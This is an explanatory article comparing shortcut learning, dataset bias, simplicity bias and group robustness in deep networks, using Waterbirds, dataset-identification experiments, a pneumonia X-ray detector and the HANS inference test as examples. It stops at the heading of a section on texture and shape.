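# Shortcut learning, dataset bias, simplicity bias and group robustness: are they one failure of deep networks?

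## What do the four names mean, and who says they name one problem?

Researchers use the terms shortcut learning, dataset bias, simplicity bias and group robustness when discussing one kind of failure in deep neural networks, in which a network scores well on ordinary tests by relying on a cue its designers never intended, then goes wrong when the cue is absent or misleading. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected many such cases. Networks that recognise cows on grassland miss cows on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

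Several surveys treat all or most of these terms as names for one problem. A dataset of edited bird photographs helps show what each term means.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset to study networks that rely on the background of a picture. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which outlines every bird, and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". Water scenes show ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The network has to predict the bird's label. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear in front of the matching scene, while in the test images half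 do.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

The full counts appear in the supplement to *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for raising accuracy on such groups when nobody has labelled them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the same four training sizes but assign them to the wrong groups, with 3,498 waterbirds on water. A table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swap. We know these are errors because Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, of 56, consists of waterbirds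 on land.

A rule that uses only the background, labeling birds on water as waterbirds and birds on land as landbirds, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Answering "landbird" every time would already be right on 76.8%, because landbirds are so common, but the background rule cuts the errors from 1,113 to 240 without using any information about the bird.

On the test images the same rule is right exactly half the time. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set so that they could measure accuracy on the rare combinations, but when they report an average, they weight each group by its share of the training data. The background rule would therefore score 95% on average, even though it would score zero on two of the four groups.

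### The vocabulary, on the same birds

A *feature* is any property of the input that a model can use. The *core feature* is the one the designers want it to use, here the bird itself. A *spurious correlation* is an association in the data between the label and a property that is not a core feature, here the background. The images that go against this correlation form the *minority groups*. In Waterbirds, these are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021, *Just Train Twice*). The majority groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

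Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the network parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the network's prediction, and ℓ a number that grows with the error. The formula has no term for backgrounds or birds and counts every image equally, so the 240 awkward images carry 5% of the weight.

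A network that recognised every bird would have a lower loss than one that followed the background rule and made 240 mistakes, so ERM does not require the background rule. But a large network can also lower the loss by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found that their standard networks fitted practically every training image, including those in the smallest groups, but did much worse on one group of test images than on average. The training objective does not determine which of these solutions a network learns, so an explanation of the outcome has to consider the learner as well as the data.

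An *i.i.d. test* (for "independent and identically distributed") uses fresh examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. If Sagawa and colleagues had held back a random portion of their training images, about 95% of the birds would again have matched their scenes, and the background rule would have scored about 95%. An *out-of-distribution test* uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, as the balanced Waterbirds test set does. Geirhos and colleagues stress that an i.i.d. score cannot distinguish an intended rule from an unintended one when both work on that kind of data. On Waterbirds, a separate score for each group would also reveal the difference, if the test contained enough waterbirds on land to give a reliable figure.

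In statistics, calling a correlation "spurious" means that it is not causal. For the journal version of *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used the word in this sense. In 126 papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it would not generalise to new data, and in 104 because it was irrelevant to the task. Other reasons were that a human would not use the correlation or that using it did harm, and many papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang note that Waterbirds depends on a judgement of relevance, because its makers assumed that the background has no bearing on what kind of bird is in the picture.

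That is a sensible assumption for a bird classifier, but it does not come from the images. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. The same 4,795 images could be used for either task.

### Four names, four objects

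*Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between a dataset and the world or task it should represent. A bird classifier should work for any bird in any place, but the Waterbirds training images rarely show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The name describes the data, so we can establish the bias by counting images, before training a network.

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions among those that fit the data. Kirichenko and colleagues describe an extreme form, in which a network relies only on simple features and ignores complex ones that predict the label equally well or better. The term refers to a property of the learner, meaning the network together with its training procedure. On Waterbirds, a lake may be easier to learn than the build of a gull, but the tendency, if a learner has it, does not depend on that dataset.

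A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on other data where the intended rule would still work. *Shortcut learning* is the process of arriving at such a rule. The obvious candidate here is classifying a bird as a waterbird because the background is water. Because a shortcut is something a network has learned, identifying one requires testing how that particular network responds when bird and background disagree, and counting the images in a dataset is not enough.

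*Group robustness* means performing well on every predefined group of examples, and not only on average. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. The name describes a standard for testing, and it can also serve as a goal for training. Sagawa and colleagues replace the overall average in ERM with the average loss ℓ̄_g in each group g, and minimise the largest of these:

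minimise over θ: max over g of ℓ̄_g(θ)

They call the method group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Someone has to define the groups first, and in Waterbirds they are the four combinations of label and background. Group robustness is the only one of the four names that refers to something desirable, so the failure would be a lack of it.

### The claims that it is all one problem

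The best-known and most carefully worded unifying account comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who set out to show that many of deep learning's problems can be seen as "different symptoms of the same underlying problem", which they call shortcut learning. They open with a comparison to Newton, whose law of gravitation explained both the tides and the orbits of planets. Tides and orbits are different phenomena with a common explanation, and Geirhos and colleagues make the same kind of claim about deep learning's problems. They also limit the claim. On unfair decisions by algorithms, for example, they write that some of the problems, "but not all", are linked to shortcut learning.

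They attribute shortcuts to both the data and the learner. The dataset must offer an opportunity for a shortcut, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass, and here they use the term "dataset biases". Shortcuts also depend on how a network selects and combines features, and they list the bias of standard optimisation methods towards simple functions among the influences on that selection. Their explanation thus covers three of the four names, with dataset bias and simplicity bias as contributing causes and shortcut learning as the result. It also includes low accuracy on underrepresented groups, as a consequence of strategies that serve the majority.

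Geirhos and colleagues mention several older terms for work on the same phenomenon, among them dataset bias and the *Clever Hans effect*. Hans was a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, using blinders to block the horse's view, and reported in 1907 that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. The questioner unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it. This cue was always present when the commission watched Hans, so Pfungst's experiment with blinders was in effect an out-of-distribution test.

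Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) appear to make a stronger claim in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They write that researchers have studied spurious correlations "under various names, such as shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness, simplicity bias", which makes the four sound like synonyms. But a page later, in a section on related areas, they treat group robustness, shortcut learning and simplicity bias as distinct "adjacent fields" that share "some overlapping principles" with the study of spurious correlations.

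The survey's details support the weaker wording, because Ye and colleagues use each name for something different. They trace spurious correlations to selection biases in datasets, and they say that simplicity bias makes networks vulnerable to those correlations. They describe shortcuts as the spurious correlations that a model has learned, and group robustness as a perspective on mitigation.

Ye and a larger group of colleagues changed the wording in a later version of the survey, retitled *The Clever Hans Mirage*. The phrase is now "referred to under various terms", and the list no longer includes dataset biases. This fits the rest of the survey better than the 2024 list did, because the survey treats dataset biases as a source of spurious correlations, which can hardly be another name for them. The older list still circulates, though. Bell and Wang quote it in full and call its entries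 "guises" of one issue.

Steinmann and colleagues make the most explicit claim that several terms name one problem, but only one of their terms, shortcuts, is among the four discussed here. They write that shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders "describe the same fundamental issue". They describe bias as a potential origin of shortcuts, and simplicity bias as one explanation of why models favour them.

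Even the terms they group together have different meanings by their own definitions. A spurious correlation links an irrelevant feature to the target, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A confounder, in the causal sense they recommend keeping, is a common cause of two things. For example, a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which label it gets. They equate only Clever Hans behaviour outright with a shortcut.

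Steinmann and colleagues also object to the formal definition in the Ye survey, which requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label and to occur with more than one label. Suppose every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land. The background would then predict the label perfectly, so the definition would no longer apply, even though the background would be just as irrelevant to the bird as before. The objection seems right, and it matters for group robustness too, because the two minority groups in such a dataset would be empty and a training method that targets the worst group would have no examples from them.

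The most recent argument for unity, by Delzer and Bender, is based on shared aims. They call the research landscape "terminologically fractured" and say that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. Their list includes shortcut learning, simplicity bias, Clever Hans, distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation, a training method that favours features whose relation to the label stays stable across different sources of data. They argue that all these communities want models to rely on causally relevant features. They may well be right, and a shared aim is a good reason to compare remedies side by side, as they do. But it does not make a property of a learner the same thing as a method for correcting it. They explain the failure as a sequence in which networks tend to prefer simple features, exploit these as shortcuts, and then perform worse when conditions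 change, especially for minority groups.

Other recent papers also use the names for different things. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of traces that cameras leave in images, calls dataset bias "a frequent origin of shortcuts" and says that models prefer shortcut features for their simplicity. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), on recordings of patients' speech, describes the Clever Hans effect as "closely related to" shortcut learning and dataset bias.

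The surveys can be read in at least two ways. The four names may be interchangeable, or they may mark different points in a process that often runs from a skewed dataset, through a learner's preference for easy features, to an unintended rule and poor results on some group. Deciding between these readings means asking whether each of the four can occur without the others. Can a network learn from the skewed Waterbirds images and still classify by the bird? Can a learner strongly prefer simple functions without harm, or take a shortcut when the intended feature is just as simple? Can a network do badly on waterbirds on land merely because it has seen only 56 of them, however it uses the background? A single clear case of separation is enough to show that two names are not synonyms. Showing that they have no common cause would take much more, because a process that usually runs to the end can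 still sometimes stop halfway.

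## What makes a dataset biased?

We can establish the bias in Waterbirds by counting images. Bias is harder to establish in an ordinary collection of photographs, because we would need a record of the visual world to compare the collection with. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) pointed out that such a record would itself be a dataset and might have its own biases, so they compared datasets with each other instead.

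### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Torralba and Efros's best-known test is a game called Name That Dataset. If several datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, it should be very hard to tell which of them an image came from. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets then popular in object recognition and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier before deep learning, to name the source of each image. On new images it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

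This is partly unsurprising, since some datasets contain street scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cut out of the images in five datasets. The classifier still identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the car in LabelMe.

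They then tested whether such differences matter for ordinary recognition. They trained a separate classifier on each of six datasets to find images containing a car, and tested every classifier on all six. Their measure was average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one. Classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. Every dataset counted equally as a test set in both averages, so the drop cannot come from some datasets being harder than others. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on that dataset and averaged 26.7 on the others.

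Results from a single classifier can be misleading, though. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, because people were very easy to find in two of them.

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes:

- **Selection bias:** collectors prefer certain kinds of picture.
- **Capture bias:** photographers tend to shoot an object in similar ways.
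- **Label bias:** people draw the lines between categories differently, so that one labeller's "grass" is another's "lawn".
- **Negative set bias:** a car detector also learns from images without cars, and a dataset can include only a tiny sample of everything that is not a car.

They tested the last of these directly by keeping each dataset's own cars and people in the test but drawing the remaining images from all six datasets. Detectors trained on three of the datasets then did about 20% worse.

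### The same game with modern networks

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied datasets, which they hoped would be less biased. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with these. Their main test used three datasets: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, which pairs images from across the internet with text; and DataComp, whose image-text pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a modern image network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network identified the source of 84.7% of individual test images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

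The result hardly depends on the choice of network. AlexNet, a design from 2012, reached 77.8%, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Liu and He also tried all twenty combinations of three datasets from six. Accuracy was above 62% for every combination and above 80% for sixteen of them.

Liu and He added a control to check whether the network had simply memorised its training images, although memorisation would not have helped with new ones. They drew three pseudo-datasets at random from YFCC alone, so that there was no real difference to find. With small sets, the network learned the source of every training image but did no better than guessing on new ones. With 100,000 images per set, it failed to learn even the training images. With the real datasets, more training images meant higher accuracy on new ones, so the network must have found patterns that run through whole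 datasets.

Liu and He also repeated the cross-dataset test. Their datasets share no labels, so they used a method that learns from images alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. On each of the six datasets, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with no more images in total, did best on average.

### Which cues give a dataset away?

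*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) altered images from YFCC, CC and DataComp to keep only one kind of information at a time, and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
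| A map of what each region shows, such as sky or wall | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

Almost every kind of information is enough to do much better than chance. Some of the differences are easy to describe. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has more products and digital graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp's makers may have caused part of this difference by keeping images that resembled those in ImageNet, where a single object often fills the picture.

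Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring*, argue that much of the accuracy has little to do with what the pictures show. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing an image to fit a network leaves faint traces of its original size. To test whether classifiers use these traces, they gave meaningless generated textures to networks trained on the three datasets. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, one network assigned 808 to DataComp. When they shrank every real image to half the usual input size and enlarged it again, which blurs the traces, the accuracy of the same type of network fell from 84.2% to 70.9%.

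Liu and He had tried to rule out such traces by adding noise, blurring the images and altering the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these changes remove compression and colour artifacts but leave the traces of resizing largely intact. The texture experiment is good evidence that image size matters to these classifiers.

They go further and conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than earlier work claimed. They had an algorithm sort the images into three groups by visual similarity, without telling it the sources. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images, whereas the same procedure recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, with 82% accuracy. This evidence is weaker. If all three datasets contain people, landscapes and products in different proportions, an algorithm that sorts by content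 will separate people from landscapes, and its groups will match the datasets poorly even though the datasets are skewed. The accuracy on written descriptions also counts against the stronger conclusion, since a paragraph of text should carry little trace of an image's size. Both content and processing help identify an image's dataset, and the 84.7% figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

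### The same test on text

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, played the dataset-naming game with text collections used to train language models. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all consist of text from Common Crawl, and their makers cleaned it in similar ways. A small language model still learned to name the source of a passage with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the model reached about 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

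No single cue explains this. Removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting lowered the two-way accuracy from 87.4% to 72.4%. A classifier that saw only how often each word occurred still reached 63.5%, so vocabulary differs as well.

Language models also reproduce the signatures of the datasets they are trained on. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three language models, each trained on a different dataset. A classifier trained on the original datasets matched 89.2% of the generated passages to the right dataset, almost the same as its accuracy on real text. Reproducing a signature is not a shortcut, because it helps a language model do what it is trained to do, which is to predict text like that in its dataset.

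Mansour and Heckel called these signatures "bias" in an earlier version of their paper. They switched to "fingerprints" because readers might take "bias" to mean prejudice about gender or race. The new word is also better because it doesn't imply that an identifiable dataset is flawed.

### From a signature to a cue

A high score in Name That Dataset shows that a classifier can detect differences between the datasets, but not which of them, if any, misrepresents the world. A low score would not show that the datasets are unbiased, because two datasets with the same skew are hard to tell apart. Liu and He's lowest three-way score, 62.8%, came from a combination that included DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl.

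A high score also doesn't show that a network trained for another task relies on the signature. The game's only task is to name the source, but in other tasks a signature becomes a spurious correlation only when it correlates with the label. For example, detecting a dataset's usual image size doesn't help a network trained on that dataset recognise cars, unless the images with cars differ in size from those without.

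This can easily happen when people combine datasets. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) worked with breast scans from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, where only 149 of 5,997 cases were suspicious. They added abnormal cases from two other datasets to the training data, hoping to improve detection. Without the added cases, the model ranked a suspicious exam above a normal one 73.7% of the time. With them, it did so between 62.0% and 64.4% of the time, depending on which cases were added.

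In a separate test, a classifier using the same image features could tell the three datasets apart almost perfectly, even though all the images had been processed identically. Every normal exam came from Newfoundland, so during training any sign of a different origin was a sign of disease. That cue was useless on the test set, where all the exams came from Newfoundland. Reliance on the cue would explain the drop, but the added cases were also mostly clear-cut cancers, and some were scans of old film. The drop alone does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

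Networks can also tell which dataset a chest X-ray came from. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one did so almost perfectly for four public datasets. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes such results mainly to pixel brightness and texture, and little to anatomy.

### Annotation artifacts

In some datasets, the cue correlates with the label because the people who wrote the examples introduced it. The best-known case is *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral".

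To build the large SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, researchers showed premises to paid online workers and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the single words and short word sequences in the hypotheses. Nobody can do the task properly without the premises, but the classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test examples. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

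The workers' habits explain how this is possible. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of a contradiction. To write a sentence that follows from the premise, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences they tended to add a purpose or reason. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In their example, the premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sentence that followed from it was "There are animals outdoors". Even "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described pictures of dogs.

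Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns *annotation artifacts*. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists statistical irregularities, partial-input heuristics and hypothesis-only bias as other names for them. A sentence with "nobody" in it can be correctly labeled a contradiction, but the dataset is biased if such sentences appear much more often under one label than the others. Deleting examples may not remove the bias. If we removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a cue for the other two labels.

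Newer ways of making or analysing the data have not removed the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artifacts in examples written by language models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypothesis.

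The 67% figure describes the dataset, not how a model given both sentences reaches its answers. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples by whether their simple classifier had got them right. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That is plausible, although the second set may also be harder for other reasons. Later test sets such as HANS, in which simple cues often lead to the wrong answer, measure this reliance more directly.

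### Correlations from the world and from sampling

The workers' habits produce what *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al.) calls a *sampling-induced* correlation, one that arises from how people collected the data. The paper's example is a bird dataset in which pictures of waterbirds have a photographer's signature and pictures of landbirds do not. Outside the dataset, signatures have nothing to do with the kind of bird.

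A *world-induced* correlation exists before anyone collects data. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a representative set of photographs would show a link between bird type and background. The Waterbirds dataset mixes the two kinds of correlation, because it is modeled on a link that exists in nature but its makers chose the link's strength.

The line between the two kinds is not always clear. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million web images that still carried camera data. Pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers have to stand far from the players. This is a real fact about photographs of football but not about the game itself, and taking the pictures differently would remove it.

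The word "bias" may not fit a correlation that is as strong in the world as it is in the dataset. If a dataset showed each bird species in a country in proportion to how often it occurs, and showed each bird where it was found, a statistician would call it an unbiased sample. The background would then be useful evidence for classifying birds from the same country in their usual places, and a network that ignored it might make more mistakes.

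On the other hand, Torralba and Efros wrote that it makes little sense to talk of a bias-free representation without specifying the observer and the task. If the task is to recognise a bird wherever it appears, a faithful sample contains too few waterbirds on land to test a model well, and perhaps too few to train one. Researchers also use "historical bias" for patterns in the world that we may not want a model to reflect. Steinmann and colleagues see little technical difference between these patterns and other correlations that come from the world, although the reasons for objecting to them may differ.

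The word therefore fits when we compare the data with the task, but not when we compare them with the world. The two kinds of bias call for opposite remedies. More faithful sampling would remove the photographer's signature but preserve the link between waterbirds and water. Weakening that link requires data that deliberately depart from the world, as in the balanced test set of Waterbirds.

### An opportunity that a network may not take

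However a correlation arises, a network can rely on it but won't necessarily do so. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that the internal representations of image networks reflect how a picture was compressed and which camera took it. In the later *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation between compression setting and class. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then saved a chosen share of the class's images with that setting and the rest with settings picked at random.

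When all the settings were random, the trained network's representations contained almost no information about compression. As the link grew stronger, they contained more, and the network's predictions about content depended more on compression. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell clearly when the link was strong, but not noticeably when it was weak. Accuracy rose on test images that had the same link as the training images, so an i.i.d. test would have made the growing reliance on compression look like an improvement.

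In another experiment they changed only the training procedure. Randomly altering the colours of training images, blurring them and turning some grey made the network far less sensitive to both compression and camera, even though ImageNet itself still contained the same correlations.

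## When does a learned rule count as a shortcut?

A network trained on images with compression cues can score higher on an i.i.d. test by relying on them. You can't tell from the score alone which rule the network has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn into four classes, each contained in the one before. A shortcut is a rule in the third class but not the fourth.

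### Stars and moons

Their example is a set of simple images, each showing either a star or a moon. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The four classes are:

1. All possible rules, most of which do not even fit the training images. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails because moons contain white pixels too.
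2. Rules that fit the training images. Some of these work only on those particular images, which is overfitting.
3. Rules that also work on new images of the same kind, and so pass an i.i.d. test. At least three rules do this here: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. The intended rule, which is to judge by shape. It still works when the objects move or change size.

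Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It classified new images of the same kind easily, but did no better than guessing when stars and moons could appear in any of the positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether these images lead to a shortcut therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

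### Why an i.i.d. test cannot settle it

Let f be the intended rule and s a shortcut, and let ε be the probability that they give different answers on an example drawn like the training data. Their accuracies on such data can differ only because of the examples on which they disagree, so:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(s)| ≤ ε

In the stars-and-moons images, ε is zero for shape and location. The two rules would get identical scores on an i.i.d. test of any size, and nothing in the training images favours either rule.

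In Waterbirds, ε is about 5%, so a large i.i.d. test could separate a perfect bird recogniser from the pure background rule. But real networks are rarely perfect, and a network that uses the bird but sometimes confuses a gull with a pigeon could also score 95% overall. To tell that network from one that uses the background, we would have to look at the images on which the rules disagree.

An out-of-distribution test supplies more of those images, but only for the rival rules its makers thought of. Moving the stars and moons around exposes a rule based on location, but a network that counts white pixels would still pass, because the moons are still smaller.

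### Pneumonia and hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but in only 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans.

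Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. On new scans from the same two places, it ranked a scan with pneumonia above one without it 93.1% of the time. On scans from Indiana, it did so 81.5% of the time. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH scans by hospital alone would have scored 86.1%, because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other scans came from the NIH. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of scans from both places.

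So the hospital was a useful cue, and a network could detect it. To test whether the pneumonia detector used it, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. In each set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | Correct rankings, same two hospitals | Correct rankings, Indiana |
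|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% / 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% / 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% / 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the detector did on scans from the same hospitals, but it did no better on scans from Indiana. The Indiana scans included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the apparent fall in the Indiana column is uncertain. The lack of improvement there is clear, however, and is strong evidence that the detector used the hospital as a cue.

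The heatmaps that highlighted metal tokens in the scans came from the second network, which was trained to name the hospital. Even that network could do this without the tokens, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. Later accounts often simplify the case. Ye and colleagues, for example, write that models trained to detect disease rely on the tokens "instead of learning the pathological features of the disease".

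The pneumonia detector also seems to have learned something about the disease. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the scans come from the same one, yet the detector still ranked scans correctly 80.5% of the time at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this may come from other cues. Inpatients at Mount Sinai had pneumonia more often than emergency patients, and a network could perfectly distinguish the two groups' portable scans. But the detector scored no lower in Indiana than at Mount Sinai or the NIH. The drop from 93.1% looks more like the loss of an extra cue than a failure to read X-rays. The taxonomy sorts whole rules, so it has no obvious place for a rule that is partly a shortcut.

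### Word overlap and meaning

Natural language inference models, which judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, can exploit annotation artifacts in the hypothesis alone, but they can also misuse both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models make this judgment by checking whether the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. They described three versions of this heuristic. In the broadest, the model accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. In the second, it accepts only an unbroken run of those words, and in the third, only a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

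These heuristics are usually right in MultiNLI, so McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, in which each is wrong half the time. They wrote 30 sentence templates, generated 1,000 examples from each, and tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best known was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. It scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set.

| Heuristic | Example where it fails | MultiNLI training examples for / against | BERT on HANS, heuristic right | BERT on HANS, heuristic wrong |
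|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Complete unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50%. Only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples (less than 0.1%) contradict the broadest heuristic, so getting all such cases wrong would barely lower a model's score on an i.i.d. test.

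McCoy and colleagues also tested people on a sample of the sentences, which helps show whether the sentences are simply too hard. Online workers were right 76% of the time and three linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so their mistakes did not follow the heuristics.

BERT could also learn the distinction. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to the training data, its accuracy on every part of HANS rose to about 100%, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. Part of this gain probably came from memorising templates, because BERT did well on some templates left out of training and failed completely on others. But on a separate set of short sentences comparing two things, its accuracy where word overlap is misleading rose from 28% to 73%. On longer sentences it rose only from 26% to 33%. The original training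 data apparently did too little to make BERT use what it could learn about word order.

Even before the extra training, BERT did not always follow the heuristics. It got every example wrong when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but it got about half the examples right when the premise put the relevant clause after "if" or "unless". HANS shows that BERT's answers mostly agree with the heuristics, which is weaker than showing that BERT computes them.

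### Texture and shape

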